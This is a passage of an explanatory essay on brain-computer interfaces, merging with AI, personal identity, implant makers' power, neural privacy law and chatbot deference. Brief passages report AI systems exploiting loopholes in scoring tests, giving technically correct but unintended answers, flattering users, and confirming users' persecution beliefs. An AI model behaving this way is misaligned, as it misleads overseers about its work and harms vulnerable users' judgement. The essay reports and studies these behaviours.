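Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits a second but denies that this figure captures experience. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a carnival game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could send that decision through a very simple implant and have a robot throw the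 ball, but would miss all the fun of playing.

Angle adds that a device may need to record a lot of data to extract a few bits. A speed camera, for example, must take a sharp photograph of a number plate to read its few characters. This is a good reason to build implants with more electrodes, but the extra electrodes don't give a person more decisions to send through them.

The estimate also depends on the method. Zheng and Meister put listening to English at 13 bits a second, but cite an estimate of 39 for speech across 17 languages. Much of the gap comes from how fully each calculation accounts for listeners' ability to predict what comes next.

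It is less clear whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the mouth or hands. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that existing measurements cannot rule this out because they all come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. Vikash Gilja, an engineer quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023), thinks Musk is referring to mental images. Sending an image straight into another person's visual cortex would save many words of description.

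Musk could therefore be right that some thoughts would travel better through a cable. But his argument depends on people keeping pace with machines that are millions of times faster, and they still could not do so even if the estimate of human speed were too low by a factor of five or ten.

### Choosing takes a second, understanding takes longer

Ten bits a second adds up to 288,000 bits in an eight-hour working day, or 36 kilobytes, far less than one photograph on a phone. Even at 50 bits a second, the total is 180 kilobytes.

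Yet people can give consequential orders through a slow link. At 10 bits per second, a person could pick one of 1,024 options (2^10) every second, and hardly any job requires that many decisions. A president who signs or vetoes a bill conveys one bit, and so does an engineer who presses an emergency stop button.

Understanding the options takes longer than communicating a choice. Suppose an AI system offers an official 1,024 plans for a city's transport, each 500 words long. She can indicate her choice in one second, but at 250 words a minute she needs about 34 hours to read them all. An implant that transmitted her choice instantly would save her only that one second.

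The system could make her job easier by showing her only the two plans it ranks highest. She could read both in four minutes and choose between them with a single bit. But narrowing 1,024 plans to two takes nine bits, so the machine would have supplied nine-tenths of the information in the decision.

A faster link into the brain could deliver all 1,024 plans at once, but the official would still have to work out whether each plan's bus timetable was realistic and who would lose their parking. She would be in the same position as the minister who signs orders she cannot understand.

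Zheng and Meister expect that cars will eventually drive themselves on roads built for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and they advise people to stay off those roads, as snails should stay off highways. A machine working at 1,000 bits a second makes choices a hundred times as fast as a person working at 10, so a supervisor who had to think through each choice as fully could check only one in a hundred. Organisers of StarCraft matches between humans and machines have slowed the machines down to make up for the difference in speed.

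Some implants might speed things up by letting a computer act before the user has decided. Angle told Forlini that an implant could eventually detect that someone is hungry, work out what they want to eat and perhaps order it through a delivery app. Jiang explains that an implant can pick up a word that someone considers and then rejects, or an action that they prepare and then cancel. These signals help a computer predict what a person will do, but they become instructions only when the person selects and confirms them. Confirmation takes time, so a system that skips it is faster but gives the user less control.

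### What implants could do by late 2026

By November 2026 about 26 people were using Neuralink's implant, up from seven a year earlier, Forlini reports. Synchron, its closest rival, had implanted its device in 15 people, five of them in the previous year. Surgeons can implant Synchron's device without opening the skull. All of Neuralink's users have severe disabilities, and they use the implant to text friends, post on social media and play video games. No company yet sells such an implant in the United States. Chad Bouton, who runs another neurotechnology company, expects the first regulatory clearance within three or four years.

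The implants work increasingly well. *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one Neuralink participant steered a cursor at 11.32 bits a second. The company had trained its signal-decoding software on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) describes the resulting cursor speed as higher than that of healthy people.

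Speech has improved too. In 2021 the record-setting implant let a user write by imagining handwriting, at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with the paralysing disease ALS had reached 75 words a minute within a week. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the error rate at 5.8 percent of words, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. By the typist's formula this is about 6 bits a second. The result comes from one person, and Neuralink did not say what kind of test it used.

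Other systems have lasted outside the laboratory. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with ALS used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis, independently every day for two years with 99 percent accuracy, and could work full time. In September Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

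These are large gains for people who could otherwise hardly communicate. They also bring implants to roughly the rate at which Zheng and Meister think everyone else operates. The next few years should test their prediction, which will have failed if users reach hundreds of bits a second on tasks that require a fresh choice each time. If the rates level off at a few tens, the brain is probably the bottleneck.

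A November 2026 study of enhancement found that no brain-computer interface on sale had shown robust improvement beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions. The study was published by RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank (reported in Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation*, 2026). Controlling a computer by thought is also older than the publicity suggests. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* notes that researchers have helped people control computer games with their minds for more than 20 years.

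Sending information into the brain is much harder than reading it out. When researchers stimulate the brain area for touch in the hand, people report buzzing from one electrode, tapping from the next and a cool feeling from another. In the visual area, each electrode produces a small spot of light or darkness, but the spots do not combine into a picture. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, Kozai (2026) compares stimulation to putting a charge on the wiring of an office building. The lights flicker and the speakers crackle on every floor, so people can tell there was a message but not what it meant. The two-way link that Musk and Kurzweil want depends on solving this problem.

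### Teams of people and machines

People already work closely with machines without implants, and these teams offer some evidence about what a person contributes. Chess has the longest record. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer the year before, organised a match against another grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

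Vinge proposed team chess in 1993, and an online tournament in 2005 went much as he had hoped. Anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a computer could matter more than strength at chess.

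This advantage did not last, because chess programs became so strong that the human partner had less and less to correct. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers and gives them days to think, but nearly every game in recent world championships has been a draw. In fast games, a person who overrules a top program usually makes the position worse.

Research on other tasks found a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall tended to appear when teams made decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and they did better when they created something, such as text. Adding the AI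 helped when the person was the better of the two, but adding the person usually hurt when the AI was better.

Those experiments mostly used systems that are now very old, but a more recent trial found an even larger loss. In the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

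Musk's supporters could fairly cite this trial, because part of the problem was communication. Participants often left out symptoms the model needed, and a better interface might have captured them. But participants also failed to adopt some correct conditions that the models suggested, and a faster link would not have shown them which suggestions were right.

In mathematics, people have contributed mainly by deciding what to ask and whether an answer meets the need. In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error, on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. The mathematicians chose the problems and wrote the tests that scored each attempt. The tests had to be written carefully because the system sometimes found loopholes that let it score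 well without solving the problem.

Early in 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues ran a Google system on 700 problems listed as open from the collection of Paul Erdős, a famously prolific mathematician. Experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

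The mathematicians mattered most for the 50 answers in the middle row. Each one solved the problem as written, often because the wording allowed a trivial solution. Someone who knew what Erdős probably meant had to notice that the answer missed the intended problem.

Computers can now check formal proofs, so people don't have to verify every step. They still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what they wanted to know. This gives them real control and takes few bits, but only someone who understands the question can do it.

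### When it pays to overrule the machine

A simple calculation shows why people find it harder to contribute as machines improve. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time and a person 80 percent, and they make their mistakes independently. In 100 questions, they disagree on about 23:

- The machine is right and the person wrong on 95 × 0.20 = 19.
- The person is right and the machine wrong on 5 × 0.80 = 4.

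If the person overrules the machine whenever they disagree, the team gains 4 correct answers and loses 19, so its accuracy falls to 80 percent. Overruling improves accuracy only if, in these disagreements, the person is more than 4.75 times as likely to overrule the machine when it is wrong as when it is right. If the machine's accuracy improves to 99 percent, that threshold rises to about 25.

A person adds something when they can recognise the machine's mistakes, which keeps getting harder. They can still do so when they have information the machine lacks. For example, a nurse may know that a patient hides his drinking, and a customer knows which of two kitchens she would rather live with. People also remain the authority on their own aims, though this may change if they start asking the machine what those aims are.

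If one of the machine's rare mistakes would kill thousands of people, a human supervisor with a veto may be worth having even if they wrongly interrupt the machine many times. But the supervisor must be able to tell that something is seriously wrong before the damage is done.

### Bostrom's objections and two replies

Before Musk founded Neuralink, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants were an unpromising route to superintelligence. He began with the medical risks, which include infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A patient may reasonably accept such risks to treat a severe disease, but a healthy person has much less to gain.

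The risks of implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are still hard to estimate. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence and found small, sometimes overlapping patient groups, incomplete long-term monitoring and little information from removed devices. Tu concludes that doctors should not treat any type of implanted BCI as generally safe. Devices that avoid surgery, such as those Merge Labs and Subsense are developing, would weaken this objection if they worked.

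Bostrom's other objections would apply even to a perfectly safe implant. People can already use the internet without one, and their eyes take in information at a very high rate, with a large area of the brain evolved to interpret it. He argued that people are limited by how quickly the brain can extract meaning from data, so sending in more would do little good unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it. Those parts make up most of the brain. Upgrading all of them would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, which could run on an ordinary computer without any surgery.

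He also doubted that thoughts could be sent directly from one brain to another. Computers can share files because they use common formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. Jiang similarly argues that copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another would not be enough to transfer the skill, because the pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles and past experience. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

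Kurzweil has a reply to the argument about meaning, because he plans to enlarge the part of the brain that does the understanding. Extra layers of neocortex could, in principle, examine all 1,024 transport plans at once. If that worked, it would remove the limit on understanding, which a faster link alone would not do.

But the extra layers would have to be intelligent enough to judge the plans, which makes them the artificial general intelligence that Bostrom described. The biological brain would receive their conclusion, perhaps as a strong feeling that plan 612 is best. If the brain can follow the reasons only at its old speed, it must take most conclusions on trust, as the official does when a separate machine shows her two plans. Kurzweil would answer that the layers are part of the person, so the person has understood the plans. Whether that is right depends on what makes a thought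 someone's own, not on the speed of the connection.

A newer defence of BCIs, Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (October 2026), puts less weight on individual people keeping up. Pugnet accepts that AI is outpacing human biology and says that people are trying to steer it through keyboards and screens designed for an earlier age. He distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which constrains the machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to it directly. He thinks control can work for the next few years but that only integration will last. He says people must settle the terms of integration while they can still steer AI, a period he calls the Phase Lock Window, because they will have no say afterwards.

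Pugnet gives BCIs three jobs, and the 10-bit limit affects them differently:

- **A blueprint.** Brain recordings could show engineers how to design an aligned mind. This does not require anyone to think or communicate faster, but it also doesn't connect anyone to a machine. The engineers would have to work out which features of the brain make people behave well, and many people with normal brains behave badly.
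- **A training signal.** Pugnet, like Ball, thinks AI could learn what people want from brain data. This is the most promising of the three, because a device could collect such data all day without asking its user for a single decision. But Jiang warns that software may identify an emotion or preference before it becomes a position the person is willing to express. An AI trained on passing impulses could learn values that its users would reject on reflection.
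- **More bandwidth.** Pugnet wants to widen the link between mind and machine, and eventually the mind itself. A wider link runs into the limit that Zheng and Meister measured, and widening the mind is Kurzweil's proposal again.

Even a good training signal would not give people new power to stop or correct the machine if training went wrong. People who could no longer keep up would depend on the machine having learned the right lesson.

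Pugnet's timetable is also hard to meet. He expects control from outside to last only a few years, while Bouton expects regulators to clear the first implant in three or four years, and then only for patients. Healthy people would probably have to wait longer, so control from outside could fail before most of them could get an implant.

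## Whether the merged person is still the same person and still in charge

Even if engineers solved the problem of speed, so that people with extra layers of neocortex could follow everything a superintelligence did, merging might not keep humans in control. If the person who wakes up after the operation is someone else, the person who chose to merge controls nothing. If it is the same person, the machine, or the company that maintains it, could still shape what they want and what they can do.

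### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks radical enhancement could end the life of the person who chooses it. In *Mind design*, an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), she imagines a shop in 2045 that sells brain chips. Human Calculator gives the buyer extraordinary mathematical ability, Zen Garden brings on the meditative states of a Zen master, and Hive Mind lets people experience the innermost thoughts of those they love. Someone who buys one chip would presumably still be the same person with a new ability, but Schneider worries that someone who keeps buying more might not be.

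Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), another extract, describes two ways such a customer could die. If microchips cannot support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave a body that talks and behaves as before but experiences nothing. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* adds that, if so, people should hesitate to get even one chip. Even if chips can support consciousness, Schneider writes, "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you."

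Nobody would notice either kind of death, because whoever left the shop would claim to remember entering it and to feel like the same person. Good reviews would therefore not show that customers had survived. People may also not feel free to refuse. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) carries a report of a TED talk in which D. Scott Phoenix told his audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first, and that they would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones, and then give in.

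Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern. In a passage that Nautilus quotes, he points out that even neurons, which last for years, replace all their molecules within about a month. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. If only the pattern counts, it should not matter whether cells or silicon carry it.

Schneider objects that a pattern can have copies. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan, the android has his memories and legal identity, but Jake is still in his original body with the tumour. The two share a pattern, but they are no more the same person than identical twins are. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, similarly argues that uploading works only if a mind is an abstract object, in which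 case a person could exist in as many copies as a book.

The question is practical for Altman. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that he has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

Schneider suggests that a supporter of the pattern view could add a requirement that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. The android fails this test because it begins in a different place. But an implant in a working brain doesn't break the path, nor does a circuit that replaces brain tissue in place. Her argument about copies is therefore strong against uploading but barely affects other kinds of merger. For those, she warns against too many changes but does not say how many is too many. Ordinary life also changes people a great deal. Few people would say that a four-year-old girl has died by the time she is seventy, even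 though she remembers almost nothing of being four.

### One hundredth of a brain at a time

David Chalmers, who wrote about Otto's notebook with Andy Clark, has made the best-known case that a person could survive having their whole brain replaced. In *Mind Uploading*, which reprints part of a 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) imagines a man called Dave whose surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain each month with circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left.

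Chalmers first asks whether Dave is still conscious. His consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay. Sudden loss seems unlikely, because all of Dave's experience would have to disappear when surgeons replaced one tiny part. Fading seems unlikely too, because Dave's circuits make him behave as before, so he might go on describing vivid colours while seeing only black and white. Chalmers concludes that Dave most probably stays fully conscious. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

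People can be badly wrong about their own experience, though. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. Their mistake shows when they walk into furniture. Dave would never do that, so an outsider could not tell if he were mistaken about his own experience.

Whether the man at the end is still Dave is a separate question, and the argument that he is runs as follows:

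1. After each month's operation, the patient is the same person as before it.
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
3. So the patient after 100 months is the same person as the one who began.

Anyone who denies that Dave survived has to say which operation killed him. They could say he survived the forty-ninth and died in the fiftieth, but the fiftieth was no bigger than the others and he felt nothing unusual.

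But arguments of this form can go wrong. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but someone who repeats the step often enough ends up with a single grain. Chalmers also gives an argument against surviving an upload. If a computer copied Dave's brain and left the original unharmed, most people would say that the man was Dave and the program was not. Destroying the man would not obviously turn the program into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying a method that destroyed his brain.

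The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought both sides were wrong to assume that the question always has an answer to discover. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), he considers a range of operations that replace anything from 1 to 99 percent of a person's cells with exact duplicates. Most people feel that the patient must either survive or die in each case, which would mean that some critical percentage separates the two outcomes. Parfit found this implausible, since a few cells could hardly make such a difference and no evidence could ever show where the line was. He called the question of survival "empty" in the middle cases. Similarly, if a club stops meeting and some people later start one with the same name and rules, they can call it the old club or a new one, but there is nothing further to discover once they know all the facts.

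| Share of the brain replaced | Survival requires an intact brain | A person is a pattern | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same person | Same person | Same person |
| 50% | Unclear | Same person | Either description will do |
| 100% | Dead | Same person | A replica, which is about as good as surviving |

In both Chalmers's and Parfit's examples, the new parts do exactly what the old ones did. Kurzweil's merger is different, because people would buy the new parts in order to think differently. Suppose each monthly upgrade leaves 99 percent of a person's memories, habits and values as they were. After 100 upgrades the share that remains is:

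0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Each upgrade changed little, but together they removed nearly two-thirds of the original person's character. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguished psychological continuity, an unbroken chain of small changes, from connectedness, the number of direct links between a person now and a person later. The upgraded person has full continuity with the original but much less connectedness.

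For someone who merges with AI to keep human aims in charge, connectedness matters more than continuity, because a person who cares about human control can change gradually, without any break, into one who does not.

### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit went further and denied that survival is what people should care about. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and transplanting the halves into two bodies. Neither of the resulting people would be him, but he thought this outcome was about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, Schneider's customers might lose nothing important even if they didn't strictly survive, as long as enough of their memories and aims carried on.

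Supporters of merger can't easily use this defence. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* points out that people want to merge because they want to live on, which makes sense only if personal survival matters. But they think merging is possible because they see a person as a pattern, and Parfit argued that on such a view survival does not matter in the way they assume. Someone who fully accepted Parfit's view would have less reason to merge.

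Kurzweil gave a different kind of answer in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), which also prints Schneider's views. He said that expanding how humans think is "the definition of humans". This may show that an enlarged mind is still human, but it doesn't show that the mind still belongs to the person who merged. Under this definition, humanity could stay in control even if everyone who merged had died.

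Whether the merged person remains one person also depends heavily on the quality of the connection. The NESS (2025) describes a hypothetical AI "third hemisphere", joined to the other two as closely as they are joined to each other. Parfit considered patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. In a simplified version of the tests, such a patient looks at a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other, and when asked about the colour, writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. Parfit concluded that the patient has two streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other. A third hemisphere with a wireless link might likewise become a separate mind, probably cleverer than the human one, whenever the signal dropped.

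### Living with an implant

Dave is a hypothetical person invented by philosophers, but at least 200,000 real people have devices implanted in their nervous systems, according to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* Researchers have asked a few of them whether they still feel like themselves and in charge.

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six Australians with epilepsy who had joined the first human trial of an implant that predicts seizures. The system learned the patterns of each patient's brain activity, and a handheld device gave a warning when a seizure was likely. The patient then decided how to respond, for example by taking medication or lying down.

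Four of the six patients said the implant gave them more control or confidence, and one ignored it. Patient 3 had dealt with her epilepsy by pretending it did not exist, and the device made this impossible. It was "always beeping and always red", she said, and it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. She became severely depressed. Gilbert and colleagues found a changed sense of self in only two of the six, but *Narrative Devices* considers their view of how information can affect identity too restricted. The implant did not alter anyone's brain activity, so information alone was enough to cause Patient 3's distress.

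Patient 6 had the opposite experience. She said the device "was me, it became me", and that she had found herself with it. She is almost certainly Rita Leggett, whom a later case report quotes in nearly the same words. The Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* reports that Leggett had had severe epilepsy since she was three and hardly left the house. She joined the trial at 49 and went from about three seizures a month to none in two years.

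Then NeuroVista, the company behind the implant, went bankrupt. The battery would last only three years, so the device had to come out. Leggett tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last participant to give hers up. Her seizures returned. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023), which draws on interviews over six years, describes lasting trauma from the removal. The implant had greatly increased her control of herself, but that control depended on a company she had no power over.

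Some implants act on the brain without the patient deciding each time. Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman's severe depression* describes one that interrupts the brain activity linked to a woman's low mood. She said it had changed her lens on life. She has arguably gained control of herself, since she never chose to be depressed, but she must rely on the device to distinguish illness from an ordinary bad day. Gilbert and colleagues also mention a study of 17 people with stimulating implants. Those whose illness had alienated them more before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards.

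Feeling in charge is weak evidence of being in charge. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, discuss interviews with nine people who had used brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). One of them, Nicole, began to say "I moved my arm" when she moved a robotic one. When the system made a mistake, users tended to blame themselves, and one got cross with themselves for not concentrating properly. People treat their own hands in much the same way. But Zhao and Lin also cite research suggesting that a BCI can create an illusion of control, so a merged person could sincerely report being in charge and be wrong.

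### What the maker can still do

Unlike NeuroVista's patients, Second Sight's patients kept their implants, but they lost the company's support. The Californian company made the Argus II, which sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 blind people had Second Sight's retinal implants when the company ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in 2020. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* traced some of these patients two years later. Jeroen Perk had broken the processing unit he wore and had to find a spare through doctors and other patients. Ross Doerr's doctors wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, and he struggled to find out from the company whether the scan was safe with his implant.

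A maker that stays in business can change how a device works while it is inside someone's head, which often helps the user. After many of the electrode threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place in 2024, Neuralink improved his control of the cursor by adjusting its software. The same access would let a company remove a feature or introduce a fault, and few users could check the new version before relying on it.

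Subscriptions would matter most for the closer kinds of merger. Kurzweil's extra neocortex would run on remote computers that someone would have to pay for every month. A customer who did much of their reasoning there would find it hard to cancel, even if the price doubled. Torres asks who will own the computers on which uploaded minds exist. An uploaded person would be in the weakest position, because the owner of those computers could pause, copy or edit that person.

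On Pettit's account of freedom, a company with such powers dominates its users even if it never abuses those powers. Ownership alone would not solve the problem. Even if NeuroVista had sold Leggett her implant, she would still have needed someone to replace the battery.

### Mental privacy and the law

The maker also receives data from the brain. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, argues in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) for a right to cognitive liberty, which includes mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination over one's brain. Many of her examples involve headsets, which employers can already use to detect tiredness. She accepts limits on mental privacy. The public has good reason to want to know that a lorry driver is falling asleep, for example, but that does not entitle an employer to the rest of the headset's data.

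Companies have strong reasons to collect as much neural data as they can, because more recordings improve their software. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. It found that 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits.

In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Farahany co-chaired the expert group that prepared it. The recommendation calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use by children and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. It is not binding, and the United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO.

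Some binding laws exist:

- Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.
- Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, though Colorado's law covers such data only when companies use it to identify someone. Montana and Connecticut passed laws on neural data in 2025.
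- The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain interfaces as one possible route.

Medical device regulators mainly check whether an implant is safe and works. An expert quoted in The Debrief says the US Food and Drug Administration is not equipped to deal with privacy or cognitive liberty.

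These rules deal more with data than with a patient's right to keep a device. The 2023 case report on Leggett argued that removing her implant violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects mental integrity, but the Charter does not apply in Australia. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) describes a regulatory gap over what researchers and sponsors owe implanted patients after a trial.

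China has the same gap, according to Zhao and Lin. In March 2026 it became the first country to approve an invasive BCI for routine clinical use, but none of its three sets of ethical guidelines covers a patient who no longer wants to give up an implant. Hubei province lists a price of 3,139 yuan for removing one, which may encourage removal if there is no similar arrangement for keeping it. Zhao and Lin want doctors to ask for consent again as patients get used to their devices, and to let people leave a study without losing the implant.

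The patients had agreed to removal before the operation. Zhao and Lin argue that this agreement should not bind them, because they could not have known then what living with the device would be like, and doctors do not normally hold competent patients to earlier instructions after they change their minds. This is a good argument against forced removal, but it is less useful to a patient whose device needs spare parts from a bankrupt company.

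### Skill, opinion and deference

California's law does not treat what people type into a chatbot as neural data, because it leaves out information that companies infer from non-neural sources. Yet on Clark and Chalmers's view, a trusted chatbot may already be part of its user's mind. Reliance on chatbots is also a kind of merger that researchers can study in large numbers of healthy people.

Several experiments have measured how using AI affects skill. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different tools for practising mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen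 Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors.

Experienced workers may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on Polish doctors who had become used to AI that points out growths in the colon. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they started using it. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something other than the AI may explain the drop.

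Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They argue that losing a skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Finding errors in AI-written code seems to be such a skill, since nobody can supervise the AI without it.

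Chatbots can also change opinions. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points. The researchers had told these chatbots to persuade people, whereas ordinary assistants are more likely to flatter them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted that model more.

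Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) studied deference by giving people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was secretly set to be right on some and wrong on others. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those figures, access to a chatbot improves a person's average if it is right with a probability p such that:

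25p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.375

Good chatbots are easily accurate enough that people who defer to them will usually get more answers right. But those people will also tend to repeat the chatbots' mistakes, which a human supervisor is supposed to catch.

### Deference in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The last column below applies the rates they found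 to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| What they looked for | Share of conversations | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

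Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those about software.

Some users asked Claude for a script at every step of a romance and sent it almost word for word. Claude also supplied emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. In some conversations it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. A few people came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, because "it wasn't me".

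The study has several weaknesses. Another Claude model did the rating, and the researchers report that over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so the model and the human could still have disagreed often. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. The week of data also covers only one company's users.

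Taken at face value, the rates are low and don't support the idea that chatbots have taken over most people's judgement. User ratings are more worrying. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. Companies use human feedback to train their models, so a company that gave people what they liked could unintentionally make them more deferential.

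### What implants and assistants give back

Many disabled people would find it odd to treat dependence on a machine as a loss of control. *Nearly 20 years after a stroke, a paralyzed woman is able to speak again* (Prater, 2023) describes Ann, who had lost her speech. Electrodes on her brain now pick up signals that a digital avatar turns into facial expressions and speech in her own voice. *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025) reports that an implant enhanced a quadriplegic patient's sense of empowerment and ownership, though Gilbert also saw tensions over autonomy.

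Implants that stimulate the brain can help people think as well as move. In *Subject and Family Perspectives from the Central Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Trial*, Fins, Wright and colleagues interviewed people with brain injuries and their families after a trial in which all five patients became at least 10 percent faster at a test of attention and planning. The patients and families described restored relationships and new plans, and the difficulty of getting used to them. Chatbots offer some of the same independence without surgery. For example, the app Be My Eyes lets a blind person photograph a letter or a menu and ask an AI to read it at any hour, without needing a neighbour's help.

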